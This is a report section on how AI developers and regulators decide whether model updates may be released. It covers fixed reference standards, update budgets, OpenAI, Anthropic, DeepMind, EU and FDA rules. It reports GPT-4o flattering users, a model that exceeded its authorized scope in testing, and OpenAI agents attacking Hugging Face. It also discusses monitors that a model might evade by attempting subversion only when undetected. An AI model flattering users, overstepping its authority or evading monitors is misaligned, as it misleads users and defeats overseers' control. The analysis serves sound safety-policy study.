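The usual remedy is to keep the original standard. When drug B was compared with drug A, and drug C with drug B, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing C's margin at least partly on A's original results against a placebo. A developer can likewise keep one old model as a permanent reference, or set an absolute harm tolerance and never recalculate it from the latest baseline. A tolerance fixed at 30 per 100,000 stops the compounding at that rate.

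Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this choice for software that diagnoses a disease. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version had to be better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. Three rules applied this standard against different earlier versions:

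| New version must meet the standard against | Final sensitivity, submissions steadily worse | Final sensitivity, submissions improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

In the first scenario, each submission was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures taking turns getting worse. Comparing each submission with the last approved version let both measures fall by about seven points. Comparing it with the first version prevented most of that decline.

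In the second scenario, the fixed reference did worse because once the software had become much better than the first version, a new version could lose most of the gain and still pass. Similarly, if several good updates reduce the assistant's harm rate to 8 per 100,000, a fixed tolerance of 30 lets the next update nearly quadruple it.

Comparing each update with every approved version worked well in both scenarios. For a single harm rate and a limit of 1.5 times, this means comparing it with the safest one so far. If the rate falls from 20 to 10, the limit falls from 30 to 15.

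This third rule also includes an early form of update budget. Feng and colleagues limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. An approval is bad if the new version falls short of the standard when compared with any earlier approved version. Each test uses up some of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. If it never did, later tests would have to become so strict that hardly any update could pass.

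### What a fixed reference costs

A fixed tolerance can block updates that are no more harmful than the model they replace. Once the assistant's harm rate has reached 30, an equally harmful successor has only a 5% chance of passing the release test. The developer then has to make the model safer before updating it for any other reason.

Changes in use are a bigger problem, because the reference's old results may no longer apply. In the earlier example, the harm rate rose from 20 to 38 per 100,000 when the share of sensitive conversations doubled, with no change to the model. A developer that compared new results with the recorded 20 would wrongly blame the candidate for the increase. If conversations became less sensitive, the same mistake could make a worse candidate look safe. According to the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in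 clinical trials* (2025), a margin may no longer be appropriate if the comparison drug performs differently than expected.

The developer can avoid relying on old results by running the reference, the baseline and the candidate on the same current prompts. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* similarly tests all treatment lengths in one trial, so that the standard can't shift from trial to trial. But the developer has to keep an old model running, perhaps for years, and that model may not work with newer tools. If it doesn't, harms involving those tools need an absolute limit, because the old model can't provide a comparison.

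Standards change too. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before April 2025, so older models had no recorded rate for it. When a developer adds a new kind of harm to its definition, it has to regrade the reference's replies and may find the reference unacceptable.

Even comparing an update with every approved version fails when the ranking of models keeps changing. In Feng and colleagues' simulation of this case, bad updates looked better at certain times, and final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% when the model was never updated. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

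### A budget for a whole schedule

Zhou and colleagues plan the timing of updates before anyone has trained the future candidates, as some manufacturers of medical devices must when they submit change plans in advance. Over $T$ periods, a new candidate $\pi_t$ becomes available in each period $t$, and a schedule $m$ says which candidate is in use. The best schedule solves

$$\max_m\;\mathbb E\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}V(\pi_{m(t)})\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbf 1\{V(\pi_{m(t)})<V(\pi_{m(t-1)})\}\right]\le\epsilon.$$

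The first expression is the average value of the models in use. The second is the expected number of unsafe updates, which must stay within the update budget $\epsilon$. Because even a small decline counts as unsafe, slow deterioration uses up the budget.

The method assumes that candidates get better on average, although any one may be worse than the last, so the developer can always choose the newest candidate when it updates. Releasing a candidate as soon as it is ready doesn't change which model it replaces, so the risk stays the same and users get the expected improvement sooner.

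A schedule is therefore just a list of update times, which Zhou and colleagues draw as a path through a graph. There is one node for each candidate and one for the end. The edge from $i$ to $j$ means that model $i$ stays in use until model $j$ replaces it, and it has a reward and a risk:

$$R_{ij}=\frac{j-i}{T}\,\mathbb E[V(\pi_i)],\qquad S_{ij}=\Pr\big(V(\pi_j)<V(\pi_i)\big).$$

The edge to the end has no risk because it involves no update. To estimate the reward and risk of the other edges, the developer runs the same training procedure on many historical sequences of data. The reward uses the average value of candidate $i$, and the risk is the share of sequences in which candidate $j$ was worse than candidate $i$. The risks along a path sum to the expected number of failures, even if the failures are related, because expected counts always add.

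Dynamic programming then finds the best path without checking every schedule. Let $F(j,b)$ be the highest reward of any path to node $j$ that uses at most $b$ of the budget. Then

$$F(j,b)=\max_{i<j,\;S_{ij}\le b}\big\{F(i,\,b-S_{ij})+R_{ij}\big\}.$$

The algorithm divides the budget into small steps and rounds risks up and the budget down, so rounding can't cause a schedule to exceed the budget. With 60 candidates there are about $6\times10^{17}$ possible schedules, but the computation grows only with $T^2$ times the number of budget steps.

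### A four-period example

Suppose four successive candidates have expected harm rates of 20, 17, 15 and 14 per 100,000, and value is the negative of the harm rate. The estimated chances that a replacement is worse are:

| Model in use | Replaced by model 2 | Replaced by model 3 | Replaced by model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 2 | – | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.30 |

Waiting makes replacing model 1 less risky, because the expected improvement grows faster than the noise. With an update budget of 0.40, the algorithm adds up the harm rates over the periods and discards any path that goes over budget:

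1. The only path to model 2 has a total of 20 and a risk of 0.20.
2. The direct path to model 3 has a total of 40 and a risk of 0.14. Going through model 2 would lower the total to 37, but the risk of 0.45 is too high.
3. The direct path to model 4 has a total of 60 and a risk of 0.12. Going through model 2 gives 54 and 0.40, which just fits. Going through model 3 has a risk of 0.44, which is too high.
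4. If no further update follows, the total at the end is 80 for keeping model 1, 71 for stopping at model 2, 70 for stopping at model 3, and 68 for going through model 2 to model 4.

The best schedule updates in periods 2 and 4, with an average harm rate of 68/4 = 17. Other budgets give:

| Update budget | Best update times | Average harm rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | None | 20 |
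| 0.12 | 4 | 18.5 |
| 0.14 | 3 | 17.5 |
| 0.40 | 2 and 4 | 17 |
| 0.45 | 2 and 3 | 16.75 |
| 0.75 | 2, 3 and 4 | 16.5 |

A larger budget can move an update instead of just adding one. The single update in period 3 disappears when the budget reaches 0.40.

The true risks could be higher than these estimates, so in an appendix Zhou and colleagues add a margin for error that keeps the total risk within the budget at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, with 400 historical sequences, the risk of 0.20 becomes about 0.34 and the risk of 0.14 becomes about 0.26. A budget of 0.40 then allows only one update, in period 3. With fewer than 60 sequences, it would allow none.

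### Why noisy improvement calls for longer waits

To study longer schedules, Zhou and colleagues treat value as a steady improvement with random noise. Let $\mu$ be the expected improvement per period and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. After $h$ periods the expected improvement is proportional to $\mu h$, but the noise only to $\sigma\sqrt h$. The chance that an update makes things worse is therefore

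$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt h\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\mu/\sigma$. If it is 0.5, an update after 4 periods has a 16% chance of being worse, and one after 16 periods has a 2.3% chance. If the ratio halves, the developer has to wait four times as long for the same risk.

When $T$ is large, the best waiting time is approximately

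$$h\approx\frac{2\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\left[L-\tfrac32\ln L\right],\qquad L=\ln T+\ln\frac1\epsilon.$$

The wait depends on the budget only through $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, so cutting the budget to a tenth adds a roughly constant number of periods. With 500 periods, a ratio of 0.5 and equally spaced updates, a budget of 0.5 requires a wait of 18 periods, 0.05 requires 30, and 0.005 requires 45. Cutting the budget from 0.5 to 0.005 reduces the number of updates from 27 to 11.

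If the ratio varies over time, the best schedule gives a larger share of the budget to updates made when improvement is noisy, because making those updates safer would take especially long waits.

This favorable result depends on normally distributed noise. Suppose every update also has a 2% chance of introducing a harmful behavior, however long the developer waits. Twenty updates then need a budget of at least 0.4, and a budget of 0.04 allows at most two, so the burden of safety is no longer logarithmic.

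### What the experiments found

Zhou and colleagues first simulated their assumed process with 2,500 combinations of improvement and noise. The algorithm's update counts, waiting times and risks followed the formulas closely, with correlations of 0.98 or more. This supports the mathematical approximation, but it can't show whether real models improve in this way.

They then trained simple rules for choosing between two treatments. In each of three noise settings, they generated 400 learning histories with 60 candidates each. In the least noisy setting, with a budget of 0.01, their schedule captured 82% of the gain from updating at every opportunity, compared with 53% for the best fixed interval. Dividing the risk equally among updates came closer, capturing at most 6 percentage points less of that gain than their schedule across budgets and settings.

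Their method did at least as well as every alternative at every budget. But it chose the schedule using the same estimates that later scored it, so the alternatives had little chance of doing better. The estimates are also imprecise relative to a budget as small as 1%. A replacement that was never worse in 400 histories could still have a true risk of 0.75%, which is three quarters of that budget.

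For a test on real data, Zhou and colleagues used the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned aspirin to stroke patients. The models' task was to choose who should get aspirin so that more patients would be alive and independent after six months. The researchers built 500 learning histories by resampling 15,428 patient records, trained 46 successive models in each history, and scored every model on another 3,857 patients.

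On these data, the smallest budget that allowed any update was 0.43, because even the safest useful update had about a 43% chance of making the model worse. Updating every time would have produced about 22 unsafe updates out of 45. Many of those updates may have made the model only slightly worse, since later models were trained on largely the same records as earlier ones. The histories shared patients, so they don't meet the independence condition for the stricter guarantee.

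### Which assumptions fail for language models

Candidates may not become safer on average. The treatment rules improve because each one learns from more data with the same goal, but a language model developer may change the data, the rewards and the goal, and reducing harm isn't usually the main aim of training. In the comparison of nine product families described earlier, misbehavior rose in four. If harm tends to increase, waiting longer makes an unsafe update more likely.

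The planning algorithm can still work despite this failure if the developer measures usefulness and harm separately. The reward on each edge would be the model's expected usefulness, and the risk would be the chance that the replacement is more harmful. The argument for choosing the newest candidate then requires only that usefulness improves on average. The waiting-time formula would still fail, because it is valid only if harm falls.

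Past updates are also a poor guide to future ones. A developer can retrain a small treatment rule hundreds of times, but it usually has only one history of language model updates, and recreating that history would require repeating expensive training runs. If 5 of its last 20 updates increased harm, the 95% confidence interval for the chance that an update increases harm is about 9% to 49%. Even that range assumes the next update resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when there is a new training method or a new tool.

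The method also assumes that releasing a model doesn't affect the data used to train later ones. This is false for an assistant that learns from its users. If users' thumbs-up ratings are part of the reward, as they were for GPT-4o, approval of one model's flattery can train the next candidate to flatter more. The release schedule therefore affects the risks of later models, which the method treats as fixed.

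The fixed schedule also leaves out the release test. Suppose an update is unsafe if it exceeds the harm tolerance, a quarter of candidates do, and the test passes at most 5% of those. The test then cuts the risk per update from 0.25 to at most 0.0125, so a budget of one covers at least 80 updates instead of four. This makes an update budget more realistic for a language model, provided the test's error rate is accurate.

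Counting a small regression the same as a disaster is a matter of definition, so it is easier to fix. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their budget ignores the size of the harm. The developer could instead limit the expected sum of all increases:

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{\text{updates}}\max(H_{\text{new}}-H_{\text{old}},\,0)\right]\le C.$$

These expected increases also add along a path, so the same algorithm can plan the schedule. The harm rate can't rise above its starting point by more than the sum of the increases. If the assistant starts at 20 per 100,000 and the budget $C$ is 10 per 100,000, its expected harm rate never exceeds 30, however many updates follow. A 1% chance of 1,000 extra harmful conversations per 100,000 would use up this whole budget, but only 0.01 of a budget that counts unsafe updates. The developer still has to estimate how large a rare increase could be, and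 its past updates may not include one.

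## What release rules do developers and regulators use?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users. The update is an unusually clear example of a release decision made without a fixed limit on harm, because OpenAI later explained how it had weighed the evidence.

### Why the flattering model passed

The offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Separate safety tests could block a launch, but these mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track its progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

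In the user trial, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. This evidence was weaker than it looked, because training had already rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings. If users approve of flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. A larger trial would have had the same bias and made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

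The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. They are experienced model designers who spend time with each new version in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI therefore had good numbers but also a subjective warning. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

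The rollout took a day, and ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. A stage limited to 1% of users would still have included about 5 million people. Their complaints would probably have been enough to stop the expansion if the company had waited for them.

OpenAI promised afterwards to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's impression and the trial results look good. The company said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process, and it planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. OpenAI didn't say how much sycophancy, or how many concerned testers, would be enough to block a launch.

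### A later update with conflicting evidence

OpenAI faced a similar conflict over the August 2026 update described earlier, when simulated conversations about self-harm showed a decline but the trial with users didn't. OpenAI released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate why the results disagreed. It again gave a good result from users more weight than a warning from another source, but the evidence was better this time because the trial looked for undesirable replies about self-harm, while the GPT-4o trial had measured approval.

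That result is more reassuring if the trial was large, but OpenAI doesn't give the trial's size alongside the result. Suppose a baseline model produces 20 bad replies in 100,000 conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30, the developer needs about 310,000 conversations with each model. In a much smaller trial, a rise of that size usually wouldn't be statistically significant.

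Some of the offline results have the same weakness. On challenging prompts about extremism, the share of safe replies fell from 94.3% to 90.6%, and OpenAI counts this as no significant difference. All six scores published for that category are consistent with a set of 53 prompts, of which 48, 49 or 50 received safe replies. If the set is that small and the two models' results are independent, a doubling of the unsafe share from 6% to 12% would be statistically significant less than a third of the time.

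OpenAI did find significant declines in safety in two other categories. The unsafe share rose from 3.0% to 8.6% for sexual content and from 17.3% to 23.5% for gore. These tests cover only the model, and for sexual content OpenAI also relies on a safeguard in the product to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users. A less safe model may therefore still be released if another part of the product makes up for the decline. This is reasonable as long as the developer also measures the harm rate of the complete product.

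The list of tests changes from one update to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for an October update, has an alignment section that the August report lacked. It covers tests of whether the models obey restrictions and respect warnings.

### Stages and safety cases

In November 2026 OpenAI described three stages for its most advanced models: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it advances. During research, the company keeps the model isolated from other systems. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior closely. After public release, it has to protect against misuse and misaligned behavior on a large scale.

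These decisions rest partly on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on such arguments for decades. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company thinks it is difficult to match the rigor of those industries because each new level of AI capability adds complexity. Its September 2026 guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

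An outside assessment gives an idea of what a safety case has to establish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations that will examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether a model could covertly work against its developer. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, which amount to the following:

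1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors would catch every attempt, a million tasks with no detected attempts would show, at 95% confidence, that attempts occur in fewer than about 3 tasks in a million. If monitors would catch only half, the bound doubles to about 6 in a million. If a model attempts subversion only when nobody can detect it, a clean record is no evidence that attempts are rare.

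Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Thezvi welcomes the program but says it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's internal tests have also stopped a release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope during testing. Unlike the GPT-4o update, the model never reached the public.

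An outsider can't tell from this how strict the test was, because "reliably" has no numerical definition. An agent that exceeds its authority in one task in a thousand may sound reliable, but over 10 million tasks a week it would do so 10,000 times. Without a published pass mark, outsiders also can't tell whether the model missed a fixed limit or was rejected on judgment, or whether its successors had to meet the same standard.

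OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on October 26. The report includes tests of whether the model respects warnings. On November 17, OpenAI published *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a newer Astra model.

### OpenAI's rules for severe harm

OpenAI has separate rules for the worst outcomes in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before release, a model that reaches the High level in any of them needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development.

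The framework covers an updated model if it could plausibly reach a capability level whose risks the existing safeguards don't address. This includes small updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability. Changes in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, may also count. Versions fine-tuned or compressed from a model below the High level ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly.

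The exemption depends on what a model can do, not how often it does harm. An update can weaken a model's refusals without adding any ability, as the fine-tuning studies showed. Weaker refusals matter less for severe harm if the model isn't capable of helping to cause it. The exemption doesn't apply to updates of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treats as High in two of the three categories.

OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests of ability in advance, but the results only inform the decision. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, applies what the framework calls holistic judgment to all the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or propose different conditions and stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then decides, with oversight from a board committee. The framework doesn't set an acceptable probability of severe harm.

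OpenAI may also reduce its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Even so, the required level of safety could decline as the industry's does, much as in biocreep.

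OpenAI is revising the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the plan more mildly, as an effort to evolve the framework. According to the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. The November report on GPT-6.2 still uses the High and Critical levels.

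The company also made decisions that the framework's levels don't determine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment. It didn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

One rule from the same period does set a numerical limit. When an alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. LinkedIn's rule, by contrast, expanded a release after seven days of inconclusive results. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers.

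### When Anthropic and Google DeepMind reassess a model

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also decide whether to reassess an updated model mainly by looking at its abilities. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used two numerical triggers. An updated model needed a full assessment if its effective compute was at least four times that of the last fully assessed model, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power.)

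Comparing each model with the last fully assessed model prevents a series of small updates from going unreviewed. If five updates each raise effective compute by a third, none comes near the limit alone, but together they multiply effective compute by 4.2.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy to center on risk reports, which it publishes every few months. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it adds an analysis of how that model changes the risks. Whether a model is significantly more capable is a matter of judgment.

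The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a goal of evaluating models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version requires a risk assessment when a new model is first released to the public, and another for any later version of the model that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

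The older triggers were easier to check, because someone with the training records could verify a fourfold or sixfold increase in compute. But compute is a poor guide to harm. A candidate with the same abilities as the baseline and three times its harm rate might not meet any of the old or new triggers, so the developer needs separate tests for ordinary harms.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Under the Code, a developer must explain why a model's risks are acceptable and reassess them if something materially undermines that explanation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to comply with the Code, gives three examples: further training that materially changes a model's abilities, new uses that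 materially raise risk, and a serious incident. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, the Code requires it to reassess the risks before putting the changed model on the market.

Developers must also review the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Under OpenAI's framework, a report needs no update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

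To qualify as similarly safe or safer, a model has to compare well with a safe reference model, which is normally one that has already been through a full assessment. The Code's conditions are roughly these:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause large-scale harm.
- On short benchmarks for the relevant dangerous abilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error.
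- No other known difference between the models is likely to increase the risk.

Of these rules, this one comes closest to a general test of a candidate against a baseline, but the Code doesn't put a number on "negligible". Suppose two equally capable models each answer 40% of a 500-question benchmark correctly on average. Their scores could differ by 6 percentage points by chance alone. A developer that ignores such gaps could miss a real increase in dangerous ability, but acting on them would often mean reassessing a model whose abilities haven't changed.

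The benchmarks also measure ability, so a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests could still score the same as the reference. The third condition covers this, but only if the developer knows about the difference.

The EU has a numerical limit on model changes, but it serves a different purpose: it helps determine when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties for the modified version. European Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. This limit is simple to check, but it doesn't track harm. The fine-tuning that made small models broadly misaligned in the experiments described earlier needed only a tiny fraction of that amount.

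The Code also mentions the possible safeguard of staged access, in which a developer gradually admits more users as it learns from monitoring. But the Code doesn't limit how much extra harm may occur at each stage.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the rule most similar to the statistical methods in earlier sections. A manufacturer normally needs new authorization before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since a law passed in 2022, the FDA can authorize a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The agency's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI divides the plan into three parts:

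1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the data, the retraining procedure and the acceptance criteria.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together.

A manufacturer's plan for updating software that detects a disease could require each update to find at least 462 of 500 sick patients in a test. Meeting this standard shows, at 95% confidence, that the update finds at least 90% of such patients. The manufacturer proposes the criteria and the FDA reviews them, so the numbers differ between devices. The manufacturer can't use the plan to release an update that fails the criteria.

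The 2022 law also protects against gradual decline. A manufacturer can often get a new device authorized by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the new one has to match the version the FDA authorized, not a version the manufacturer later changed under the plan. The authorized version is a fixed reference of the kind discussed in the previous section.

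A general-purpose assistant would be hard to fit into such a plan. The device has to keep its intended use and the manufacturer has to list the changes in advance, but an update to a language model can alter its answers on every subject. The third part of the plan would still be useful for any developer. For GPT-4o, assessing how the training changes worked together might have drawn attention to the risk of flattery.

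### What the rules put into numbers

This table shows which of the limits from earlier sections each rule sets:

| Rule | Harm tolerance | Change limit | Error probability | Rollout budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary updates | Judgment | None | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Judgment | Judgment: reassess if abilities may have increased significantly | None | None |
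| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Judgment | Reassess at four times the effective compute or after six months of fine-tuning | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Judgment | Judgment: reassess if performance materially improves | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Set by each developer | Dangerous abilities no higher than the reference's, within a "negligible" margin | None | None |
| FDA change plans | Acceptance criteria in each plan | Only the listed changes, within the intended use | Can be part of the criteria | None required |

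Most of the numerical change limits are used to determine when a developer has to reassess a model, not whether the model may be released. OpenAI's significance tests limit false alarms about safe models, but not the approval of harmful ones, so they don't provide an error probability in the sense used here. None of these rules has an update budget.

### Judgment or numbers

The main argument for judgment is that the rate of severe harms can't be estimated reliably. The Preparedness Framework acknowledges that developers may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. To show that a severe event has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening per year, a developer would need about 3,000 years of use without such an event, by the rule of three. Any figure it published sooner would depend on expert estimates and could seem more precise than it is.

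People can also notice a problem that nobody thought to count, as some GPT-4o testers did, but OpenAI overruled those testers. When people weigh evidence after seeing the results, their wish to release a model can influence how they weigh it. A limit set beforehand makes this harder and lets outsiders check whether the developer kept to it, just as they can check a forecast from deployment simulation against the real rate. If OpenAI had published the largest decline it would accept on simulated self-harm conversations, readers could tell whether the August 2026 update stayed within it.

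For severe harms, a developer can still put numbers on parts of the argument. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and a threshold for its effectiveness. Suppose people make 1,000 dangerous requests a year, the model refuses 99% of them, and monitoring stops 95% of the rest. If the two safeguards fail independently, the expected number that get through is

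$$1{,}000\times0.01\times0.05=0.5\ \text{per year}.$$

If everyone skilled enough to get past the refusals can also evade the monitoring, the number is 10. Separate tests of the two safeguards can establish both percentages but can't show which total is more accurate. The developer could learn more by having testers attack both safeguards together and counting how often they get past both.
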